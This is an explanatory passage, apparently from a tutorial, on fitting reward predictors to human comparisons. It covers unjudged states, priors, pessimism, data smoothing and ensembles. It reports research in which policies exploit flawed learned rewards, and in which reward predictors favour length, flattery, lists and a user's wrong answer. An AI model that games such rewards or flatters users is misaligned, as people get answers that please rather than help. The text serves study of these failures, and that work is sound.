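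Liu and colleagues report results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is better than the other. Their own 8-billion-parameter predictor outputs only a number. GPT-4o is a general OpenAI model, and o3-mini is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly:

| Predictor or judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
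|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

Longer reasoning helped o3-mini most on reasoning and coding, where a judge can work through the problem and check each answer. It helped less on knowledge questions, presumably because reasoning can't recover a fact the model hasn't learned. The Skywork predictor did best on knowledge and slightly better than the others on maths.

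The results of Malik and colleagues also vary by subject. In their benchmark, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The same Skywork predictor scored 84.1% overall, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%. On maths, though, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones in such tests. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger reasoning models have come out since, so the order may well be different now.

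The difference in compute is more lasting. A predictor with a single output processes each answer once, while a judge may write hundreds of words before its verdict. Ziegler and colleagues scored 2 million texts in a single training run, and at that scale the extra writing takes a lot of compute. A judge is more practical when it labels a dataset once, as in the Skywork project, and a predictor that needs less compute is trained on those labels to supply the reward.

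## What does a table say about states with few or no judgments?

If no judgment involves a state, the gradient for its table entry is zero, so the entry keeps its starting value, usually 0. Any other value would fit the judgments equally well, so by setting the starting value the programmer has chosen the reward of every unjudged state, perhaps without noticing.

### Zero is not neutral

Starting at 0 sounds neutral, but comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Suppose people compare three states and the best beats the middle one by 1, which beats the worst by 1. All of these tables fit equally well, as long as people compare single states or equally long segments:

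| Best | Middle | Worst | An unjudged state at 0 ties with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | the best |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | the middle |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | the worst |

An agent using the first table has no reason to prefer the best of the judged states to an unjudged one, while an agent using the last table will avoid the unjudged state whenever it can.

Gradient descent from zero produces the middle row. Each comparison raises one entry by as much as it lowers another, so the judged entries add up to 0. An unjudged state keeps its starting value of 0, which is also the average judged reward. If the programmer then shifts the judged entries to follow some convention, such as giving the best state a reward of 0, the unjudged states change rank relative to the judged ones. The same problem arises with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where a starting value of 0 is lower than any rating a person can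 give.

The average can be a poor guess because it depends on which states people happened to compare. In the earlier example with the dock, C and the puddle on E, a fit that starts from zero gives the dock 2.29, C −0.65 and E −1.64. The other six squares stay at 0, so they all rank above C, even though C is dry. If G had a puddle and nobody had judged G, the robot would drive through the puddle to avoid C.

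### One comparison against a thousand

A single comparison gives an entry a gradient, but the result can be worse than no comparison. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues show this with a three-armed bandit. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 each have 0. People compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once.

Arm 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with arm 2, and the log of wins over losses correctly puts it about 1 higher. Arms 1 and 3 are compared only once, so the same formula gives the log of 1/0 or of 0/1, and the fitted gap is infinite whichever arm wins. Arm 3 has a 27% chance of winning, and if it does, the fit ranks the worthless arm infinitely far above the best one.

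*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes that when the likelihood has no maximum, gradient descent without regularisation makes the scores grow forever. In practice the scores stay finite and grow slowly, since each further increase of 1 in the gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. But arm 3 needs only a slightly higher score for an agent to choose it.

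According to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), a fit is finite only if the network of results is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every state to every other. A chain of comparisons linking all the states is not enough. For example, if the dock's true reward is 3 above C's and the two are compared ten times, there is a 62% chance that the dock wins every time, which makes the fitted gap infinite.

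More comparisons soon get rid of the infinite errors, but the wrong ranking takes longer to disappear:

| Comparisons of arms 1 and 3 | Chance that the fit puts arm 3 first | Chance that it does so by an infinite gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 5% | almost 0 |

An agent that looks for the highest reward is more likely to go wrong when there are many rare arms, because one lucky arm is enough to mislead it. If eight of ten arms are each compared with arm 1 only once, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the eight wins its comparison.

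### What the failure theorems prove

The maximum likelihood fit converges to the true rewards if every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. For their failure theorem, Zhu and colleagues let the share of comparisons between arms 1 and 3 shrink as $1/n$, where $n$ is the total number. For any $n$ above 500, the chance that people compare these arms exactly once is at least 0.36, and arm 3 then wins with a probability above 0.26. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09. With at least that probability, two things happen:

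- The table's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any number one cares to name.
- An agent that picks the arm with the highest fitted reward gets 0 instead of 1.

The result about the agent seems much more important in practice. The expected loss becomes enormous only if training runs to infinity. With 1,000 comparisons and arm 3 wrongly ahead by 10, the expected loss is only about 0.007 too high, because the rare pair makes up a thousandth of new comparisons. A developer who checked the average loss on held-out comparisons would probably see nothing wrong, even though the agent was choosing the wrong arm.

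In their earlier work on linear predictors, Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights can converge while the agent's choices stay bad. Their example has three weights, with true values of −1, 0.1 and 0.9, and four actions:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare actions 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and the program learns the second weight from these. Only the remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, provides information about the first weight. Action 2 has a 27% chance of winning it. If it does, the fit makes the first weight as large as the rules allow, about 1.4 instead of −1, and the agent chooses action 1 instead of action 4, losing 1 unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward is at least 0.1 for any $n$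 above 1.

The fitted weights nevertheless converge in the sense of the theorem, because it measures the error with

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[(\hat\theta - \theta^\star)^\top x_i\big]^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison $i$. An error of 2.4 in the first weight affects one comparison in $n$, so it contributes only $2.4/\sqrt n$. At 100,000 comparisons that is less than 0.01, but the weight is as wrong as ever. The rewards in this example are also bounded, so infinite values can't be the whole problem.

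### Priors keep the numbers finite

The usual way to stop entries from growing is to add a prior, an assumption about the rewards made before seeing any judgments. A standard normal prior treats each reward as a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adds $\theta_i^2/2$ to the loss for every entry. Suppose arm 3 has won its one comparison. At the minimum of the new loss,

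$$\theta_3 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_3-\theta_1}}, \qquad \theta_1 - \theta_2 \approx 1, \qquad \theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3 = 0$$

The solution is about 0.27 for arm 1, −0.73 for arm 2 and 0.45 for arm 3. All the rewards are now modest, but arm 3 still has the highest.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* describes a prior that works like adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss for each player. If the opponent in these games has a reward of 0, arm 3 gets 0.73 and arm 1 gets 0.12. This prior is wider than the standard normal, so it leaves arm 3 even further ahead.

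A tighter prior does work here. With a standard deviation below about 0.81, arm 1 ranks first, and a thousand comparisons are enough to keep the prior from shrinking its gap to arm 2 by much. But if arm 1 were only 0.1 better than the others, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.25. A prior that tight would also shrink real differences between states with few comparisons, and the programmer doesn't know the true gaps in advance.

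Ranking arm 3 first may not be a mistake. If the arms' rewards really were drawn from a standard normal distribution, then after these results arm 3's expected reward would be about 0.2 higher than arm 1's. A thousand comparisons show that arm 1 is better than arm 2, but not that arm 1 is good, and the only evidence about arm 3 is that it beat arm 1. Using the prior gives a bad result on this bandit because arm 3 is in fact poor. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the goal is the best average result or a guarantee for the worst case.

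Another option is to leave states unranked when there is too little evidence. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) reports that the plain Bradley-Terry model fails severely when comparisons are scarce. Its alternative model in effect treats hard-to-rank pairs as ties, which brought the overall ranking closer to the correct one in most cases. The alternative also overfit after too many updates, so the number of updates had to be chosen by cross-validation. An agent that must pick one arm would still need a rule for breaking ties.

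### Stopping early

Since the harm builds up slowly, a program can also prevent it by stopping training early. The first training step depends only on each arm's net wins (wins minus losses). If arm 3 wins its comparison, these are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. One comparison changes an arm's net wins by at most 1, so arms that are rarely compared stay close to their starting values.

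| Method | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, with arm 1 set to 0 | 0 | −1 | grows forever | arm 3 |
| Standard normal prior | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.45 | arm 3 |
| Two fictitious games per arm | 0.12 | −0.88 | 0.73 | arm 3 |
| One gradient step of size 0.001 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.0005 | arm 1 |

One step leaves the gap between arms 1 and 2 at less than half its true size. At this step size, with one step per pass through the data, the gap comes within 1% of its final value after ten passes, while arm 3 takes about 600 passes to overtake arm 1. Stopping anywhere in between therefore gives both the right gap and the right choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why training a language model's reward predictor for only one or two epochs works well.

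But net wins can mislead in other cases. Suppose arm A beats a weak arm in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and arm B beats A in 70 of 100. A then has 422 net wins and B has 40, so the first step puts A ahead. The full fit puts B 0.85 above A, with a typical error of about 0.22, which is good evidence that B is better. Stopping early ranks B below A only because people compared B less often.

### Choosing by the lower limit

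Pessimism takes account of the number of comparisons explicitly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the principle for bandits with rated arms. The program computes a confidence interval for each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest lower limit, not the highest estimate. Let $r^-(a)$ be the lower limit for arm $a$, let $a^\star$ be the best arm and let $\hat a$ be the one that the program picks. If all the intervals contain the true rewards, then

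$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; r^-(\hat a) \;\ge\; r^-(a^\star)$$

so the loss from picking the wrong arm is at most $r(a^\star) - r^-(a^\star)$. It depends only on how well people have judged the best arm. An agent that maximises the plain estimates can lose more, because an overestimate of any arm can lead it astray. The theory calls these two requirements single-policy coverage and all-policy coverage.

With comparisons, the program needs the uncertainty of a gap, because the data say nothing about a reward on its own. The pessimistic fit of Zhu and colleagues therefore measures everything from a reference vector $v$. For a single state it amounts to

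$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(a) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi(a) - v) - f\,\sqrt{(\phi(a)-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi(a)-v)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. In the three-armed bandit with arm 1 as the reference, the deduction for each other arm is proportional to one over the square root of the number of times it was compared with arm 1. The deduction for arm 3 is about 32 times the deduction for arm 2, and arm 1 has no deduction.

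An infinite reward stays infinite after any finite deduction, so the method also needs a limit on the rewards. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, the fit puts arm 3 at 1 and arm 1 at 0, and any deduction above 1 fixes the ranking. If the limits are −5 and 5, arm 3 leads by 9 and the deduction has to be larger. The proof by Zhu and colleagues guarantees a large enough deduction by including the factor $\kappa$ from the bound of Zhan and colleagues, calculated for the largest gap allowed. With loose limits, the guarantee is therefore useful only for huge datasets.

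The other condition is coverage, which for bandits means that the best arm's share of the comparisons must not shrink towards zero. The example easily meets this condition because arm 1 appears in every comparison. But if arm 3's true reward were 2, it would probably win its one comparison, and a pessimistic agent would still choose arm 1 and get 1 less reward than arm 3 would give. One comparison is too little data to distinguish this case from the original one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method beats pessimism in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

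The choice of reference can decide the result. In the four-action example, if rewards are measured from action 3, the thousands of comparisons between actions 1 and 2 also determine the gap between 3 and 4, so the agent correctly picks action 4, although nobody has judged it. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, which here means action 2. Measured from action 2, the gap to action 1 is well known, but actions 3 and 4 get a huge deduction, so the agent picks action 1 and loses 1. The guarantee doesn't cover this choice because the comparisons hardly connect action 2 to the best action, but a programmer can't check that without knowing the best action.

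Pessimism is even harder with predictors other than tables. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that the program needs a useful upper limit on how far the best available predictor is from the true reward, and that a worst-case limit may be too crude. A table doesn't have this problem because it can hold any rewards. For a neural network, even the confidence interval is difficult to work out and takes a lot of computation.

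### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to get some of the benefit of pessimism without confidence intervals. Each comparison $i$ has a label $y_i$, which starts at 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. In every pass, the program takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the rewards, then moves each label part of the way towards the current prediction $P_i$:

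$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y_i + \beta P_i$$

Suppose the winner's label is 1, the predictor gives the winner a probability of 0.6, and $\beta = 0.7$. The new label is $0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72$, so the next pass trains on a moderate preference instead of a certain one.

The result for a pair depends on whether its rewards or its labels change faster. If the pair has been compared a thousand times, the rewards come to match the observed share of wins before the labels have changed much. If it has been compared only once, the label moves towards ½ before the rewards have changed much, so the pair stays close to a tie.

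For a table, the method turns out to be closely related to a normal prior. In each pass, a comparison moves the rewards by $\alpha$ times the difference between its label and the prediction, and moves the label by $\beta$ times the same difference in the opposite direction. (Here $\alpha$ applies to the summed loss.) Over the whole of training, the rewards therefore move $\alpha/\beta$ times as far as the labels. With small steps, the process stops when

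$$\theta - \theta_{\text{start}} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sum_i \big(y_i^{\text{start}} - P_i\big)\,x_i$$

This is exactly the condition for the best fit under a normal prior with variance $\alpha/\beta$, centred on the starting values. Zhu and colleagues instead say in an appendix that the process settles only when all rewards are equal. Their calculation seems to use one shared label for all comparisons of a pair, but the algorithm gives each comparison its own label.

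So the method has the same weakness as a prior if it runs to the end. In the three-armed bandit with $\alpha = 0.001$, setting $\beta$ to 0.001 gives the standard normal result, with arm 3 first, but setting it to 0.002 puts arm 1 first, at 0.37 against 0.26. An entry that nobody has judged keeps its starting value whatever $\beta$ is.

Zhu and colleagues tested data smoothing on a version of their difficult bandit with 10 or 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. The loss on the true preferences eventually rose for the plain and pessimistic fits, but kept falling with smoothing. When they let the policy move far from its starting point, only the smoothed rewards led it to the best arm. They suggest that the pessimistic fit did badly because the rewards had no limit. However, they ran only one random seed and note that the result depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled, so the experiment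 doesn't show how often smoothing helps.

They also trained reward predictors with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons of chatbot answers. A predictor with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and served as the true reward. The plain predictors began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the smoothed predictors' loss kept falling. A small language model trained on the plain predictor's rewards began to score lower on the true reward after a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed predictor's rewards kept improving. The trained models differed in a similar way on a second dataset, of summaries, even though the plain predictor's accuracy hardly fell there.

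The language-model results are more encouraging than the bandit plot, but the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real people also make systematic errors, and smoothing a label towards the output of a predictor that has learned the same error won't correct it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this bias, as well as noise, may contribute to the failures. With $\beta = 0.7$, a person's original label keeps a weight of only 9% after two epochs, so the first epoch's predictions matter a great deal. The researchers also found that it helped to return to the best saved version of the predictor at the end of each epoch, which is a form of early stopping.

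### When the plain fit is enough

In the failure theorems, the agent takes whichever option has the highest fitted reward. Developers of language models usually add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before this training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that this penalty can make pessimism unnecessary. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^\eta$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If the reference policy gives arm 3 a probability of 0.1% and $\eta = 1$, even a badly wrong reward can raise that probability to only about 0.27%.

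The number of comparisons that they prove sufficient for a loss of at most $\epsilon$ is

$$6\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\; C\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $C$ measures how much more often the reference policy would produce some pair of answers than the pair's share of the data suggests. They measure the loss against the best policy under the penalty, which is an easier target than the best arm. The leading factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 120 for $\eta = 1$ and 1.8 million for $\eta = 5$, so the protection fades quickly as the penalty weakens. Coverage also still matters. If the reference policy chose all three arms equally often, $C$ would be about 445,000 for the bandit data with the arms shown in random order, far more than the 1,001 comparisons available.

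Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the expected loss of an agent that takes the top answer can shrink exponentially as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, that rewards are bounded, and that the best answer leads the rest by a fixed margin in every reward function the fit can choose. The last assumption is strong because it rules out near-ties in advance. The theorem is compatible with the failure results because each answer keeps a fixed share of the data. The loss can still shrink slowly. If people compare arms 1 and 3 in one of every thousand comparisons, reducing the chance of putting arm 3 first from 27% to 5% takes about 11,000 comparisons.

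## What does a neural network say about states outside its data?

A table leaves an unjudged entry at its starting value, but a neural network has no separate entry to leave alone. It outputs a number for any input of the right size, even a screen of random noise. Adding up the training steps, using the earlier rule for how one rating spreads, shows roughly where that number comes from:

$$\hat r(s') \approx \hat r_0(s') + \sum_t \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla \hat r(s')^\top \nabla \hat r(s_t)$$

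Here $\hat r_0(s')$ is the prediction before training, $s_t$ is the judged state used at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the prediction error on $s_t$. If training on the judged states hardly affects $s'$, the prediction for $s'$ stays close to its random initial value. Otherwise it depends on the features that $s'$ shares with the judged states, and these may be the wrong features. The initial values differ between networks, so averaging several networks can reduce their effect. Averaging may not correct for a wrong feature, because networks trained on the same judgments may all learn it.

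### Values left over from the initial weights

In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, the untrained networks gave a few squares of each grid high rewards, which fell off smoothly around them. Changing the random seed moved these peaks. Training should eventually correct them, but until then the agent heads for the peaks. Many of the early clips therefore look alike, and comparing them provides little information. Agents did much better when a peak was near the goal.

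The proposed remedy is to train the network, before asking for any comparisons, to output the same number, such as 0.4, for every state the agent visits while exploring. This takes no human time. On the 49-square grid, the results were better on average than with random weights and varied less between runs. However, each method had only three runs, and a program supplied error-free comparisons.

Setting every weight to zero, as a programmer might do with the entries of a table, also makes the initial predictions equal, but the agents trained this way performed poorly. This is probably because a network with all its weights at zero can't learn from comparisons. Only the constant added at the last layer has a nonzero gradient, and that constant cancels out when the two clips are the same length.

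### Peaks in a room that the agent seldom visits

McKinney and colleagues' "stay inside" environment is a 20 by 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a gap two cells wide. True rewards range from −1 to 10, and the agent earns reward by staying in the lower room. A program compared 2,500 pairs of 30-step clips, choosing the preferred clip in each pair at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The clips contain 150,000 steps, which would be about 375 per cell if the agent had spread its time evenly. But it mostly stayed inside, and only a tenth of the comparisons came from its initial random behaviour.

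In the outside room, the network sometimes predicted higher rewards than it did for any well-covered cell. To test how much this mattered, McKinney and colleagues used relearning: they froze the predictor and trained a new policy on it from scratch. On this small grid, they could compute the new policy directly. Over 20 random seeds, some new policies earned much more true reward than the agents that had collected the data, but almost as many earned much less, with returns close to zero.

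They then averaged an ensemble of five networks, as in the 2017 method. Every new policy now did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so evaluating only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

A simple calculation shows why averaging lowers the peaks. Suppose each network's error on an unseen cell is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the best judged cell is 2 points better than the unseen cells really are:

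| | One network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on one unseen cell | 1 | 0.45 |
| Highest error among 200 unseen cells, on average | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Chance that some unseen cell outranks the best judged cell | 99% | under 0.1% |

An agent that maximises predicted reward looks for the highest error, so a moderate reduction in the typical error can make a huge difference.

Real networks' errors aren't fully independent. Averaging brings a prediction closer to what networks of that design typically output for that cell, which isn't closer to the truth if the networks tend to be wrong in the same direction. That was good enough here because the room the agent avoided was in fact worse. If the best cells had been outside, flattening the peaks in the predictions would not have helped an agent find them.

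### A reward for not seeing the goal

A network trained on few human judgments may fit them using a feature that has little to do with the task. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, collected human comparisons of short routes through a maze. A network trained on 100 of them predicted 80% of test comparisons correctly, but it gave a high reward for moving down near the start, and the policy trained on it only moved down. A second network, trained on 200 comparisons, predicted 90% of test comparisons correctly, but its policy ended only slightly closer to the goal.

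More accurate labels don't necessarily prevent this. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks directly on the true reward, using experience from expert agents. In one task, a goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner of a small grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto the block, which hides the block from view, and 0 otherwise. The network receives one picture from before each move and one from after.

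The correct rule needs both pictures, because the first shows where the goal was and the second shows whether the agent is now there. Michaud and colleagues computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and found that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. They suspected that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was. In the training data this rule is always right, since the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. To test their guess, they made pictures by hand that could not occur in the task:

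| Altered input | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | negative |

A saliency map offers only a guess about what a network might be doing, and testing the network on an altered input can show that the guess is wrong. Here the guess held up, although the negative output suggests that the network subtracted something for each visible goal rather than applying a strict yes-or-no rule.

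Michaud and colleagues then trained a policy on this network in a version of the task with goals in both corners. The predictions were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet the policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest predicted reward. A shift in all the predictions can be harmless if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Michaud and colleagues also note that the network would fail completely if the grid contained an object that removed every goal when touched. The agent would go to that object and collect the predicted reward but no true reward. They didn't run this experiment, but the result follows from the rule the network had learned.

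### A reward for a changing score

In Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction depended most on the ball's position in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and on the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game. Breakout's score display changes one step after the reward, too late to be useful. Seaquest's changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed, not recognise the digits. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score to prevent this.

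When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became very noisy. The effect on the policies was less clear:

| Game and display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
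| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display reduced the return of the Seaquest policy trained on the predictor by 24%. It reduced the return of the policy trained on the true reward by 47%, although that policy didn't depend on a predictor. In Breakout, where the predictor had never used the display, the return fell by 37%. The display therefore seems to affect the policies in some other way, or the results vary a lot between runs. The table doesn't show that relying on the score made the Seaquest policy worse, even though the predictor had clearly learned the wrong feature.

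### Shortcuts in language-model predictors

Language-model predictors also learn features, such as length or an agreeable tone, that correlate with people's choices in the training data but aren't what people were trying to reward. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) calls these features shortcuts.

The closest parallel to Seaquest is in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). In RewardBench, a standard test of reward predictors, every correct maths solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in some cases from over 95% to 73%. A predictor that relied only on the format would have scored close to zero after the swap, so these predictors were also using the mathematics, but less than their original scores suggested.

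Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five features by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. Four reward predictors disagreed with the majority on 39% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The predictors chose the list version in 89.5% of the list pairs but disagreed with people on only about 15%, because people usually preferred the list too.

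A slight imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit with jargon as its only feature would add $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18, to the reward of an answer with jargon. That is tiny compared with the value of a correct answer, but when two answers differ only in their jargon, even a tiny bonus always decides which one scores higher. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction of the predictors' bias than of its size.

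Developers who try to remove a shortcut from a predictor can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five predictors, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They paired wrong answers to school maths problems with correct ones, then had a language model lengthen the correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. An older predictor was no better than chance at the original lengths, but usually scored the lengthened correct answer above the wrong one, apparently because it was longer. Several newer predictors, whose developers had worked to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was long because they had begun to penalise length itself.

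All five predictors gave lower rewards to answers that expressed doubt. Opening the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions where a predictor had ranked the right answer first. The predictors then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, which is hard to explain as an inability to identify the right answer.

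### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

Developers usually test a reward predictor on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that this shows whether the predictor has learned the preferences in that source, but not whether those preferences carry over to other prompts and styles of answer.

The drop in accuracy depends on what changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a predictor was right 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Translating the prompts lowered this to 70.3%, while replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. When Wu and colleagues reworded both prompts and answers, aiming to keep the meaning the same, a predictor they had trained lost about 5 points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety questions. These losses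 are much smaller than a table's would be.

Prompts that ask for a particular style seem to be harder. In *RMGAP* (2026), the predictor must give the highest reward to the answer whose style matches the request. The best listed predictor, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, was right on 70% of pairs, and the worst was right on 54%. Random guessing would be right on 50%. A predictor that has learned one general idea of a good answer will often be wrong when a user wants something else.

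These predictors start from the weights of a pretrained language model, which are far from random but still influence the result. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that predictors built on Meta's Llama models tend to give higher rewards to words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma models tend to give higher rewards to words about communion, such as care for others. The language models themselves already showed the same difference. The choice of starting model can therefore determine the reward on questions that the human comparisons don't settle, much as the random seed does on a grid.

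Training on a narrow set of judgments can also change predictions about very different cases. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed a leading predictor's preferences in seven other domains. Networks are used because they can generalise from a few thousand labels, but they generalise just as well when those labels are bad.

### When every member makes the same mistake

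Five networks were enough to remove the harmful peaks in the "stay inside" grid. To see whether this works for language, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds. They then trained each copy into a reward predictor five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 predictors for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons, the 25 had almost the same accuracy. But when two predictors from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

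Predictors from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on answers that the others scored much lower. An ensemble therefore worked better if its members came from different runs. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model, using the largest predictors that they ensembled:

| Predictor | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single predictor, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
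| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

A larger predictor trained on the same human comparisons determined the winners, so it may have shared some of the errors. The ensembles also beat single predictors when judged by a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the predictors shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average of five predictors, and the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%. In the human data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no general preference for them. When a model was trained in the same way to write summaries, its summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones.

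Disagreement between predictors gives little warning of this. Suppose five predictors give a feature weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, although people don't care about it. For an answer with ten times the usual amount of that feature, the bonuses range from 8 to 12. A simple pessimistic rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the average, still gives a bonus of 8.6. In the experiments, too, replacing the average with more cautious rules usually made little difference.

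Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how much averaging can achieve. If each of $J$ predictors has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two predictors' errors, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $\rho = 0$, averaging five predictors leaves a fifth of the variance, as in the calculation for the grid. With $\rho = 0.5$, it leaves 60%, and adding more predictors cannot reduce the variance below half. In a test with real models, four predictors were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Averaging them would reduce the typical error by 18%, while averaging four independent predictors would halve it.

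In another test, Afrin and Shihab had predictors choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The average of five predictors chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single predictor. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble still missed most of the problems it could have got right. The small language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try, and the gap might be different with a better model.

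Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of $n$ unbiased predictors approaches the best achievable true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the predictors share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimal policy for the biased reward.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the predictors' scores alone. If all five wrongly add 2 points for a list, their scores are the same as if lists really were worth 2 points more. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgment or a program that checks the answer.

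## What happens when an agent is trained to maximise a wrong prediction?

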